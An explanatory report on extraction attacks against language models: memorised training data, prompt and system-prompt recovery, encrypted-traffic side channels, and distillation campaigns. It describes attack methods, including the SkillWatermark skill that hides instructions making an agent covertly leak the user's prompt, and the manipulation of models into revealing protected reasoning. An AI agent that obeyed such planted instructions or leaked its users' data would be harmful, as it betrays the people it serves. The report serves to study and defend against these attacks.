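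Cooper estimates that generating the text for 81 books from GPT-4o alone cost at least $11,500. A reader would get scattered fragments and would need the book itself to put them in order. Both points weaken Liu and colleagues' suggestion that the extracted text could substitute for buying the book.

Liu and colleagues' paper now includes a breakdown by length that largely supports Cooper's criticism. When the models were fine-tuned on one author and tested on others, they covered an average of 48.5% of each book, but 77% of the covered words were in runs of five to nine words. Only 5.6% were in runs of 50 or more, or roughly 3% of an average book. The share was much higher for a few books. GPT-4o reproduced 69% of *Coraline* and 44% of *The Hunger Games* in runs of at least 50 words, which are far too long to assemble from a summary. Cooper accepts that the long runs are genuine. The evidence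 therefore supports the claim that fine-tuning can make models reproduce long memorised passages, but doesn't show that they have memorised most of a typical book.

### Distinguishing memory from a good guess

The comparison Jayaraman and Evans used for hospital records also works for text. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) propose measuring how often a model reproduces similar text it was not trained on. They tested this on OLMo 2 32B, an open model with public training data. Given the start of a Wikipedia passage, the model produced exactly the next ten tokens 7.5% of the time for passages in its training data and 1.8% of the time for comparable passages outside it. About a quarter of the apparent memorisation was therefore text the model could have predicted without training on it.

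They turn this into a test for a single passage. The tester calculates how likely the model is to produce the passage, does the same for N similar passages that it cannot have seen, and computes

p = (1 + number of unseen passages that score at least as high) / (N + 1)

If 4 of 999 unseen passages score at least as high as the passage being tested, p is 5/1,000, or 0.5%. A small p is evidence of memorisation, but a large p doesn't rule it out, since another prompt might still extract the passage.

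A model can also memorise a passage that nobody could extract in practice. For books and Llama 3.1 70B, Cooper and colleagues found that a probability of generating a 50-token passage as low as 1 in 10²⁷ could be high enough to show that the model had memorised it. An attacker would never see that passage by sampling. The researchers therefore reserve "extractable" for passages that a model is nearly certain to produce within a realistic number of queries. A copyright dispute about what the weights contain may depend on evidence of memorisation, while someone worried about a leaked phone number needs evidence of whether it can be extracted.

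### What makes a model memorise

Language models are more likely to memorise text that is repeated in their training data, and larger models memorise more. GPT-2's training data included a document that listed the same web links many times. Carlini and colleagues tested some of these links and found that the largest version of GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, could reproduce every one that appeared at least 33 times. The medium version reproduced about half of those and the smallest none, unless the researchers gave them part of the link as a hint. All the repeats were in one document, so a record can be at risk even if it is not widely published.

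Later models show the same effect of size. In Nasr and colleagues' tests, memorised text made up 0.29% of the output of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA and 0.79% of the output of the 65-billion-parameter version. This dependence on size allowed Nikolić and Li to use a model's memory to estimate its parameter count. Nasr and colleagues also found more memorisation in model families that had trained for longer. Language may matter as well. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that, among similar languages, models tend to memorise more from those with less training text.

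### Deduplication, filters and differential privacy

If repetition causes memorisation, removing duplicate text should reduce it. The evidence is less clear than that reasoning suggests. Nasr and colleagues compared ordinary Pythia models with versions trained on deduplicated data:

| Model | Memorised share of output | Different passages found |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.45% | 811,000 |
| Pythia 1.4B, deduplicated | 0.58% | 838,000 |
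| Pythia 6.9B | 0.55% | 1,281,000 |
| Pythia 6.9B, deduplicated | 0.60% | 1,314,000 |

Deduplication did not reduce the total amount of memorised text these models produced. It may still have protected the most repeated passages, which these totals would not show. Carlini and colleagues also warn that developers often remove only duplicate documents or paragraphs. This leaves repeats within a document, so it would not have removed the list of links.

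Output filters block replies that match protected text. Google's filter sometimes made Gemini return empty replies while Ahmed and colleagues were extracting books, but they could reduce this by changing their requests and settings. Neither filtering nor training a model to refuse removes the memorised text from the weights. Liu and colleagues found that the original version of Llama 3.1 405B readily reproduced books, while the version trained to follow instructions almost never did. Fine-tuning the instruction-trained version on Murakami's novels brought most of the memorised text back.

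Differential privacy acts during training instead, and comes with an exact guarantee for each record. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in a single record, and let M be the training procedure. For every set S of possible models,

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The developer chooses ε and δ, and smaller values give stronger protection. With ε = 1 and a negligible δ, adding someone's record to the training data can raise the probability of any result from 1% to at most 2.7%. An attacker who thought there was a 50% chance that the record was included could become at most 73% sure, whatever questions they asked the model.

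The guarantee covers one record, but one person's data may appear in several. If someone's phone number appears in ten records, the multiplier for all ten together rises to e^(10ε), or about 22,000 when ε = 1, which offers almost no protection. Carlini and colleagues give this as a reason differential privacy is hard to apply to web pages, where the same details can appear on several sites.

Developers usually achieve differential privacy by limiting each record's influence on a training step and adding random noise. This slows training and makes the model less accurate, particularly on rare cases. In the warfarin study, Fredrikson and colleagues reported that differential privacy prevented the inversion attack, but that the loss of accuracy made the risk of harm to patients from wrong doses too high.

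Jayaraman and Evans, by contrast, found that differential privacy did not stop attackers from inferring sensitive attributes. The results are compatible because differential privacy limits the effect of one record, while a pattern shared by thousands of records survives unless the noise is strong enough to blur it. In the warfarin model, the attacker exploited the same link between genes and dose that doctors needed, so noise that hid it from the attacker probably hid it from the doctors too.

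### Fine-tuning on private records

A business that fine-tunes a model on customer emails or medical notes should assume that anyone who can query the model may be able to extract some of them. Private records often repeat the same details, which makes those details more likely to be extracted. One customer's name and address may appear in dozens of support tickets, and each additional training pass repeats them. Removing identifying details and repeated passages before training lowers the risk, but Carlini and colleagues caution that some private data will always slip through. It is therefore safest to limit access to the model to staff who are already allowed to read the records.

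Fine-tuning can weaken the original model's refusals, so they are not a reliable safeguard. Protecting only the answers in the training examples is not enough either. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling* (2026) considers an attacker who knows a response used in fine-tuning and tries to recover the private prompt paired with it. Diffusion language models generate text by filling in gaps, so an attacker can ask for the beginning of a conversation as easily as the end.

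The business can test for memorisation more reliably than outside researchers can, because it knows which records it used. Before training, it can set aside a random sample of similar records, then later apply Cooper and colleagues' test to both the sample and the training records. With 999 records set aside, it could flag memorised records at a false alarm rate of 0.1% per record. Near-copies of training records in the sample would hide memorisation. If the training records score no higher than the sample, the test has found no memorisation, though a different prompt still might.

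Passing that test does not show whether a model reveals population patterns. A lender's model could reveal which combinations of job, postcode and age it associates with default, and someone could apply that pattern to people who have never been the lender's customers. Differential privacy for individual records would not prevent this. If the pattern itself is sensitive, the business has to either restrict who can use the model, or leave out the sensitive attribute and check that it cannot be inferred from the others.

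## Recovering the prompts of users and operators

An attacker can also use a model's outputs to reconstruct its prompt. Most commercial chatbots begin with a system prompt, which the operator writes and keeps hidden. According to *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026), the system prompt defines the model's role, safety policies, output format and use of tools, and may contain business logic. *PSM* (2025) calls it the "secret sauce" that turns a general model into a specialised product. A competitor who obtains the prompt can copy the operator's work for almost nothing.

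A user's prompt can be more sensitive than an operator's, because people ask chatbots about their health and legal problems and paste in confidential emails. RAND lists surveillance, data theft and impersonation among the motives for recovering these prompts.

Attackers usually have more evidence about a system prompt than about a user's prompt. *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* (2025) points out that a customer can collect many outputs that depend on the same system prompt by querying a product, while someone trying to recover a user's prompt may see only one output. An eavesdropper on the network sees only encrypted packets.

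### From probabilities back to the prompt

Suppose one prompt mentions diabetes, another mentions asthma, and both end with a yes-or-no question. The model may answer "yes" to both with almost the same probability. But the first prompt probably makes "insulin" slightly more likely as the next word, and the second "inhaler", even though neither word has a realistic chance of appearing. Someone who can read the probabilities of unlikely words therefore learns something about the prompt.

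In *Language Model Inversion*, Morris, Zhao and colleagues (2023) replaced one word near the start of each of 100 Wikipedia texts with a synonym. The model's next-token probabilities still differed slightly many words later, mainly for unlikely tokens.

They then trained a second model, an inverter, to reconstruct the hidden prompt from the log-probabilities that Llama 2 gives all 32,000 tokens in its vocabulary for the first token after it. The researchers cut this list into 42 pieces and fed them, as if they were words, to T5, a language model with 222 million parameters. After training on 2.33 million examples, T5 exactly recovered 27% of new prompts given to Llama 2 7B and 23% of those given to the chat version.

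Many of the other guesses had the right structure but the wrong names. A question about John Steinbeck's *Of Mice and Men* and the Nobel Prize came back as one about J.D. Salinger's *The Catcher in the Rye* and the Pulitzer. Names may be the most sensitive part of a private prompt, so a guess can score well on word overlap and still miss what the attacker wanted.

The method worked poorly unless the inverter had nearly the whole list of probabilities. An attacker could rebuild the list with logit bias, but at 16 bits of precision this would take about 512,000 calls for a single prompt.

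In *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues reduced the number of log-probabilities an attacker needs at each step. The 2024 attacks had shown that the log-probabilities of slightly more than d tokens contain the same information as the full list. For gpt-3.5-turbo, that means about 4,600 log-probabilities per step instead of 100,277, so an attacker can observe 21 steps with fewer log-probabilities than one step required before.

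Extra steps help because some parts of the prompt affect the answer only later, and because models often repeat or paraphrase their prompts. With 64 steps, Nazir and colleagues recovered 51% of prompts to Llama 2 Chat exactly. They recovered 60% of prompts from a separate set of coding tasks. The best result on the newer Llama 3 was 33%. They attribute the lower rate to more thorough safety and instruction training.

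Neither method transferred well to other models. The usual measure is token F1, which combines the share of guessed tokens that are right with the share of the prompt's tokens that the guess contains. Morris and colleagues' inverter for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat scored 76% on that model but 44% on the 13-billion version and 43% on the 70-billion version. Nazir and colleagues' 16-step inverter fell from 84% to 47% on the 13-billion version, and to 38% on Mistral 7B, a model from another company. To get good results, an attacker would therefore have to run many known prompts through the target model itself.

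A provider can block both methods by removing logit bias. Ellis and colleagues reported that most commercial providers had done this by July 2026.

### Recovering a prompt from text alone

Morris and colleagues also trained an inverter on Llama 2 Chat's text, without probabilities, but it did not recover any prompts exactly. They concluded that the only foolproof protection was to return text alone and set the temperature to 0, so that the model always picks its most likely token.

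In 2024, Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov showed that text reveals more than this. Their method, output2prompt, compares about 64 answers to the same hidden prompt. The table shows the share of prompts to Llama 2 Chat that each method recovered exactly.

| Method | What the attacker uses | General prompts | Coding prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | All probabilities, one step | 23% | 8% |
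| Nazir and colleagues | Some probabilities, 64 steps | 51% | 60% |
| Output2prompt | About 64 text answers | 21% | 17% |

Output2prompt also transferred better to other models than the methods based on probabilities. On Mistral 7B, it had a token F1 of 61%, compared with 38% for the method of Nazir and colleagues, who suggest that an inverter trained on text has to learn general clues, while one trained on probabilities learns the peculiarities of a single model.

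Suhail, Naidu and colleagues (2026), in *PTP*, needed only one answer per prompt. They had the target model write a passage starting from each token in its vocabulary, reversed the passages, and used them to train a new model from scratch to predict the previous token instead of the next one. After further training on 400 real prompts, the new model could write backwards from the end of an answer into the prompt.

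They report an exact match of 65% for a Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters, but this probably doesn't mean that they recovered 65% of prompts in full. A fully recovered prompt has a token F1 of 100%, so the average token F1 can't be lower than the share of exact recoveries. Yet the reported average is 64%, and the paper gives output2prompt an exact match of 25% and a token F1 of 21%. The 65% is therefore not comparable with the 51% in the table.

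When the same inverter worked from Llama 2's answers, its exact-match rate fell to 17%, but it still often captured the meaning of the prompt. That may be enough for a competitor who only wants a system prompt that produces similar answers.

### Extracting an operator's instructions

System prompts are much harder to reconstruct than ordinary ones. Nazir and colleagues scored 38% and 34% on token F1 on two collections of system prompts, compared with 89% on general prompts. They think the gap exists because developers train chat models not to reveal their instructions. Further training on 50 examples from each collection raised the scores to 51% and 44%.

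Attackers can also try to get the model to repeat its instructions. Morris and colleagues tried 20 such requests. The best one recovered 37% of prompts exactly from the base version of Llama 2, but none recovered any prompt exactly from the chat version.

More recent attempts have been more successful. *Just Ask* (2026) describes using AI agents to extract system prompts from leading commercial models through ordinary API access, and concludes that "prompt secrecy is not achievable with current technology". *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings* (2026) found that existing attacks did worse when prompts were longer and more structured, or when the attacker could see only part of the output. These results are compatible because a less accurate attack can still be useful. The second study took its examples from three public collections of leaked system prompts,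 so many operators' instructions are already public.

### Why streaming leaks information through encryption

Chatbots usually stream their answers token by token so that the user doesn't have to wait. Encryption hides the text but barely changes its length. For the usual ciphers,

size of encrypted message = size of original message + a constant

Suppose the constant part of each message is 100 bytes and the answer is "I have an itchy rash." If each word is one token, including the space before it, the eavesdropper sees this:

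| Token | I | have | an | itchy | rash | . |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Characters | 1 | 5 | 3 | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Packet size in bytes | 101 | 105 | 103 | 106 | 105 | 101 |

Subtracting 100 gives the length of every token. Some services resend the whole answer so far with each new token. For those, the eavesdropper subtracts each packet's size from that of the next.

The times between packets also reveal information. Many providers use speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them together. Predictable text passes the check more often, so it arrives in larger groups and with different timing. Soleimani, Jia and colleagues (2025) showed that these variations can leak information about encrypted prompts and answers.

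### Reading answers from token lengths

In *What Was Your Prompt?*, Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues (2024) tried to reconstruct text from token lengths. They found exposed token lengths in 11 of the 16 services they examined, including ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot and Anthropic's Claude, but not in Google's Bard.

Lengths alone leave many possibilities. In "She has a ____ and a _____", at least 880 nouns fit the first gap and 905 the second, which gives 796,400 sentences. To narrow the choice, the researchers trained language models on hundreds of thousands of GPT-4 answers to translate lengths into text. Because chatbots often use stock openings such as "Yes, there are several", one model specialised in the first sentence or so. A second reconstructed the rest, using each sentence it had guessed as context for the next.

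On 10,000 test answers, the attack reproduced the answer's opening almost perfectly 29% of the time and got its topic right 55% of the time. For whole answers, these figures fell to 5% and 38%.

"Captured its topic" is a generous description, because Weiss and colleagues counted an attempt as successful if a standard measure of similarity in meaning exceeded 0.5. One attempt that counted as successful reconstructed "mental focus and productivity" as "weight loss and inflammation" in a sentence about food. An eavesdropper would learn that the user had asked about diet but would be wrong about why.

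The attack also worked on real network traffic. It captured the topic of the opening 38% of the time for ChatGPT in a browser and 41% for Copilot, although the researchers had trained their models only on GPT-4's answers. The rate was 18% for OpenAI's API, which sent tokens in pairs.

### Finding one topic among thousands of conversations

An eavesdropper may be able to identify the topic of a conversation without reading the answer. In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested whether someone watching encrypted traffic could tell that a conversation was about the legality of money laundering. They wrote 100 versions of a question on this topic and sent each one 100 times to 28 models. They also sent 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora, then trained classifiers to separate the two groups by the sizes and timing of the packets. They tested the classifiers on versions of the question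 that were not in the training data.

They scored each classifier by the area under its precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged conversations that are about the topic, and recall is the share of conversations about the topic that the classifier flags. A perfect classifier scores 100%, and guessing would score about 50% in this test. The best classifier for each model scored at least 98% on 13 of the 28 models. The lowest of these scores was 71%, on Amazon's Nova Lite.

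In real traffic, the topic would be much rarer. If there are 10,000 other conversations for every one about money laundering, then

precision = R / (R + 10,000 × F)

where R is the recall and F is the false alarm rate, the share of other conversations that the classifier wrongly flags. The table shows the results when the classifier catches half of the target conversations.

| False alarm rate | False alarms per target conversation | Precision |
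|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 0.5% |
| 1 in 2,343 | 4.3 | 10.5% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1 | 83% |
| None | 0 | 100% |

McDonald and Bar Or project 100% precision at these odds for 17 of the models if the classifier catches 20% of target conversations, and for eight of them if it catches half. Microsoft's *Whisper Leak* (2025), a blog post about the research, concludes that a government or internet provider could "reliably identify" users who ask about sensitive topics.

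The test was too small to support such a strong conclusion. For four models, the projected precision drops from 100% to 10.5% when the recall rises from 20% to 50%. A single false alarm among 2,343 conversations, a fifth of the Quora questions, would produce exactly that figure. So "100%" appears to mean that the classifier made no false alarms in a test of about that size. By the usual statistical rule, zero false alarms in 2,343 conversations is consistent with a true false-alarm rate as high as 1 in 780. At that rate, a classifier with 20% recall would have a precision of only 1.5%. The researchers repeated the test with different random splits, which reduces this uncertainty but does not remove it. Microsoft acknowledges that the precision figures are projections limited by the amount of test data.

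The Quora questions also covered a wide range of subjects, so the test doesn't show how often a classifier would confuse money laundering with a similar topic such as tax evasion.

The danger is greater for someone already under suspicion. If one in ten of a person's conversations is about the topic, a classifier with 50% recall and a false alarm rate of 1 in 100 has a precision of 85%, compared with 0.5% if only one in 10,000 conversations is. An eavesdropper could also wait for several alerts about the same person. In a larger test on GPT-4o, collecting more training data also improved the classifiers.

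### Padding and batching

Providers can hide token lengths by adding meaningless text of random length to each message, called padding, or by batching several tokens into one message. Cloudflare added padding in March 2024, in response to Weiss and colleagues. After McDonald and Bar Or notified providers in June 2025, OpenAI and xAI introduced fixes in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Some other providers declined to act or did not reply.

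OpenAI and Microsoft put the random text in a field called "obfuscation", and Mistral in one called "p". Google, Anthropic and Alibaba already batched tokens, probably for other reasons. Larger batches helped, but not consistently. The attack scored 99% against Alibaba's Qwen2.5 Plus, which sent about 4 tokens at a time, 91% against Claude 3 Haiku, which sent 6, and 84% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, which sent 18.

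McDonald and Bar Or tested padding on Microsoft's live service. They used recorded traffic to simulate batching and a third defence, which sends fake packets at random times. The table gives the classifier's score for GPT-4o mini, which was unusually hard to protect.

| Defence | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Random padding | 97.5% | 92.9% |
| Batches of five tokens | 98.2% | 94.8% |
| Fake packets | 98.1% | 93.3% |

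These reductions look small but could matter a lot when the topic is rare. In the main test, before any fix, the same model on Microsoft's service scored 93.4%. With 10,000 other conversations for every target one, a classifier that caught 10% of the target conversations would have had a precision of just 2.3%. This supports Microsoft's judgement that, with its padding, the attack is no longer a practical risk, at least for rare topics and the classifiers tested.

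Fake packets protected some other models better. The score based on packet sizes fell from 90% to 72% for Grok 3 mini, but did not fall for Gemini 1.5 Flash. This defence also doubles or triples traffic.

Padding doesn't hide how many tokens arrive together. *When Speculation Spills Secrets* (2024) reports that even when every token was padded to the maximum size, an eavesdropper could use variations caused by speculative decoding to identify prompts and responses with more than 50% accuracy. Sending the whole answer at once would hide the individual tokens, but the user would have to wait, and an eavesdropper could still see the answer's total length unless the provider padded it. Microsoft advises worried users to choose a service that doesn't stream, use a VPN, and avoid sensitive topics on networks they don't trust.

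### Later attacks and the traffic of AI agents

*SkillWatermark* (2026) reports that padding and batching have made the 2024 token-length attack ineffective. Researchers have since tried other ways to recover text. *NetEcho* (2025) describes an attack that finds known conversations with similar traffic and uses a language model to adapt their text to the observed packets. The attack could approximate the answer the user received, but the prompt was harder to recover because the attack had to rely mainly on the prompts of those similar conversations.

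Pouryousef and colleagues used traffic to sort prompts into six categories, including summarisation, coding and mathematics. They chose the right category 67% of the time from the answer's packets alone, compared with 17% by chance. They most often confused coding with mathematics, both of which tend to produce long, step-by-step answers.

They also studied teams of two to five AI agents working on ten kinds of task, including contract analysis and medical reasoning. Agents call a model repeatedly, so they produce more traffic than a person asking a single question. With all the agents' traffic, the researchers identified the kind of task about 86% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. With one agent's traffic, they were right 67% to 78% of the time, depending on how the team was organised. Without message sizes, they were still right 54% to 59% of the time, so padding alone would not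 hide what the agents were doing.

These experiments gave the eavesdropper several advantages. As in their test of model identification, Pouryousef and colleagues used their own server, and every conversation belonged to one of the categories in the training data. When they trained on teams organised one way and tested on teams organised another way, accuracy fell to 52%. They did not test commercial services that pad or batch their answers.

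In *SkillWatermark*, the attacker hides instructions in a skill, an add-on that tells an agent how to do a task. The instructions make the agent's traffic follow patterns that encode information about the user's prompt. An eavesdropper who knows the encoding can read this information without collecting example traffic for every possible prompt. The attack works only if the user installs the attacker's skill, so an organisation may be able to stop it by vetting the skills its agents use.

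## The distillation campaigns against American AI companies

A company that distils another company's model works mainly from the answers that every customer sees, rather than from text the provider tried to keep secret, such as a hidden prompt. In February 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each reported that outsiders were distilling their models on a large scale. Anthropic and OpenAI named Chinese companies, and the US government did too in September.

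### How a student learns from a teacher

The company sends the stronger model, the teacher, a large number of prompts and saves the answers. It then trains its own model, the student, to make each token of those answers more probable. Training minimises

loss = −Σ ln q(yₜ)

where yₜ is the token at position t of the teacher's answer and q(yₜ) is the probability the student gives it after reading the prompt and the earlier tokens. A token to which the student gives a probability of 5% adds 3.0 to the loss. If training raises that probability to 60%, the token adds only 0.5.

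The formula does not include the teacher's width, depth or weights, so two teachers with different designs would train the same student if they gave the same answers. Wildeford argues in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models* that the campaigns matter to Chinese progress. But "reverse-engineering" is a misleading name for them, because the student's owner learns nothing about how the teacher is built. The student's weights will not match the teacher's, and nobody knows how to recover the weights of a teacher this large. The student also has its own output matrix, so signatures based on that matrix cannot show which teacher it learned from.

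Imitating answers is only one use of a stronger model. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, describes developers who also use it to write practice problems, remove errors from training data and grade the student model's work. For grading, the student attempts a hard task many times, and training reinforces the attempts that the stronger model marks highly. The student learns from its own attempts, with only the marks coming from the stronger model.

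### What Anthropic reported

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of conducting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The number of exchanges varied widely among the laboratories.

| Laboratory | Exchanges | Main targets | Grounds for naming the laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
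| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, rewording politically sensitive questions | Request metadata traced to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Coding, tool use, operating a computer, vision | Metadata that matched senior employees' public profiles |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use by AI agents | Metadata, infrastructure, and timing that fitted its product roadmap |

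Anthropic does not sell Claude in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, so the laboratories bought access from resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the laboratories' requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, another replaced it. Many of the prompts looked harmless individually, but they were recognizable as distillation because hundreds of coordinated accounts sent tens of thousands of variations on one prompt, all aimed at the same narrow skill.

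Anthropic found the MiniMax campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

In June 2026, Anthropic told two US senators that Alibaba had used about 25,000 fake accounts for 28.8 million exchanges between April and June, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts*. That was more than the three February campaigns combined. By September, Anthropic's figure for Alibaba was 151 million exchanges, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military researchers and tech giants caught using Claude*. That figure comes from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, so it may include the 28.8 million. Anthropic now blamed seven Chinese laboratories.

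Anthropic also accused Moonshot of secretly passing Moonshot customers' requests to Claude, presenting Claude's replies as coming from Moonshot's Kimi model, and keeping some of the exchanges for training. If that is true, those customers' prompts were also going to Anthropic without their knowledge.

### The US government's advisory and its dates

On 8 September 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI published a joint advisory on Chinese companies' distillation of American models. The agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". They called distillation the core of these companies' development strategy and "not merely a supplement".

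The agencies' account of DeepSeek contains an error. They wrote that DeepSeek distilled 12 American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. But DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, before most of those 12 models existed.

| Listed as a source for V3 and R1 | Released |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews | Spring 2025 |
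| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 | August 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 |

DeepSeek later released updated versions of both models, and the agencies may have meant those. That would explain Claude 3.7 but not Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out after the period the agencies gave. GPT-4 and GPT-4o are old enough to have contributed to the original R1. The error makes the list an unreliable guide to what went into R1, the model that made DeepSeek famous, but it doesn't show that DeepSeek is innocent.

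Moonshot's list also includes gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model that Moonshot could run without deceiving anyone. The agencies also report that MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to develop its own software. This would break Anthropic's rules on access from China, but writing software with a model is not distillation.

### The campaign to extract hidden reasoning

A reasoning trace, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, is valuable for training because it shows a student model how to reach an answer as well as the answer itself. OpenAI hides its models' traces from customers. *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, which OpenAI published on 30 September 2026, describes an attempt to extract them.

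OpenAI dated the first activity to 1 July. On 24 and 25 July, more than 4,000 users made 16,000 attempts, and OpenAI eventually linked over 15,000 users to similar prompts. It reported that it had fully stopped the campaign by 28 July. A limit on each account's usage would probably not have caught the campaign, because users averaged only about four attempts each over the two busiest days.

The operators manipulated the models into reproducing protected reasoning as visible text, without breaking OpenAI's encryption or getting into its databases. The Hacker News' *OpenAI Disrupts Reasoning Extraction Campaign Linked to Moonshot AI Associates* (2026) connects the campaign to a weakness that outside researchers described in August. Claude, Gemini and GPT all gave customers encrypted traces that were not tied to one user, conversation or model, so an attacker could get a provider's weaker model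 to reveal what a stronger one had written.

The researchers warned that the same weakness could expose private data and let an attacker hide instructions inside an encrypted trace. A trace could also contain dangerous information even when the model's final answer was a refusal. OpenAI has since blocked the method that let someone with another user's encrypted reasoning recover its contents.

OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" of the activity to people associated with Moonshot, but did not know whether all of it was connected. Johnson (2026) notes in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI published no technical evidence for naming Moonshot. The company told Johnson it was withholding further information for security reasons.

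### What the companies saw and what they inferred

A provider can see the prompts it receives, the accounts that send them, the payment methods and the timing, but not what a customer does with the answers. It can observe that these accounts made millions of repetitive requests. It has to infer that a laboratory's management ordered the requests, that the laboratory trained a model on the answers, and that the model improved as a result. Each of these inferences is less certain than the one before.

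Anthropic's case for the first inference is fairly strong. It found shared payment methods and synchronised traffic, traced some accounts to named employees, and sometimes had confirmation from other companies that had seen the same actors. MiniMax's quick switch to a new model, shortly before it released its own, also fits training better than ordinary use. But Anthropic has not published the underlying records, so outsiders cannot check them. Its totals may also include some unrelated requests, because the resellers deliberately mixed them in.

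OpenAI made a similar charge in February, when it told the House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek employees had written code to obtain American models' outputs. Google reported more than 100,000 prompts in a single campaign to extract reasoning from Gemini but did not name a culprit.

These companies compete with the ones they accuse. Anthropic has long supported limits on chip exports to China, and argued in its February post that the campaigns strengthen the case for those limits. Its reports of what happened on its own servers therefore deserve more confidence than its conclusions about Chinese progress or American policy.

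### Replies from China and the charge of double standards

None of the three laboratories had answered Anthropic's February accusations when TechInformed reported them. DeepSeek had responded to an earlier version of the charge during peer review of its R1 paper, which *Nature* published in September 2025. Its researchers told the reviewers that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that the underlying model had trained on web pages that may have included text written by other companies' AI. Their denial covers only deliberate copying of reasoning for R1, not anything DeepSeek did later.

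The Chinese government responded to the American measures by warning of "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain Chinese models, Martindale (2026) reports in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai argues that Washington is using distillation as a pretext for new technology controls because it is uneasy about China's advances, particularly its open models.

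Critics also accuse American companies of hypocrisy. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic paid $1.5 billion in September 2025 to settle a lawsuit by authors who accused it of downloading their books from pirate libraries to train its models. The settlement covered roughly 500,000 works, at about $3,000 each. American companies also learn from Chinese models. Asia Times reports that in July 2026 the American start-up Thinking Machines Lab announced that it had based the design of its model Inkling largely on DeepSeek-V3 and begun the later stages of training with data generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

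Of the two cases, the authors' is the closer parallel, since they too objected to a company taking their work without permission to build a competing product. In the other, Moonshot had published Kimi K2.5's weights for others to use and Thinking Machines disclosed what it had done, whereas the Chinese laboratories allegedly used false accounts to get round a ban. Anthropic's conduct towards authors does not affect whether its evidence against Alibaba is accurate, but it weakens the moral argument that nobody should train on work without the owner's consent.

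OpenAI uses "adversarial distillation" to mean any systematic, unauthorised use of one model's outputs to improve another. CNAS restricts the term to distillation done for a foreign adversary, so its definition would not cover an American company that did the same thing to Claude.

### How much of China's progress distillation explains

CNAS argues that Chinese companies must gain a lot from distillation, because capable companies in a fiercely competitive market would not otherwise invest so much in it. It also quotes Wang Xiang of Fudan University, who said that Chinese AI companies must "break free from their reliance on shortcuts", and notes that few companies in China sell expert-made training data. This evidence suggests that Chinese developers value distillation, but it does not show how much weaker their models would be without it.

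Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI estimated that the 16 million exchanges contained 150 to 400 billion tokens. Epoch AI estimated that the full set of example answers used to fine-tune DeepSeek's R1 contained 6.4 billion tokens. Comparing these estimates, CNAS concludes that even a third of the extracted text would exceed the R1 set "by orders of magnitude".

The ratio is actually smaller, because a third of Lambert's estimate is 50 to 133 billion tokens, or 8 to 21 times 6.4 billion. Assuming an equal split is also wrong, because DeepSeek accounted for less than 1% of the exchanges. At the same average length, its share would be about 1.4 to 3.6 billion tokens, which is less than R1's fine-tuning set. MiniMax's share would be roughly 120 to 310 billion, so the comparison is much more persuasive for MiniMax than for DeepSeek.

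Controlled experiments are better evidence of how much distillation helps, and DeepSeek reported one in January 2025, using its own R1 as the teacher. After fine-tuning on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 72.6% of the problems in AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. A model of the same size trained without a teacher, by trial and error (reinforcement learning), solved 47.0%. DeepSeek concluded that distillation was effective and economical, but that going beyond the best existing models might still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

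An earlier experiment found much less benefit. In 2023, Arnav Gudibande and colleagues trained open models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters initially thought the resulting models nearly matched ChatGPT, but more careful tests showed that they had mostly learned its style. On tasks that the training answers did not cover well, they closed little or none of the gap with ChatGPT.

These results are compatible because distillation can teach a particular skill very well if the examples concentrate on it, but it teaches broad knowledge poorly. Anthropic says the Chinese campaigns concentrated on coding and tool use. Neither experiment measures the gain to a model with hundreds of billions of parameters that is already close to its teacher. Epoch AI has found meaningful improvements on specific benchmarks in publicly available distilled models, but CNAS describes those measurements as limited.

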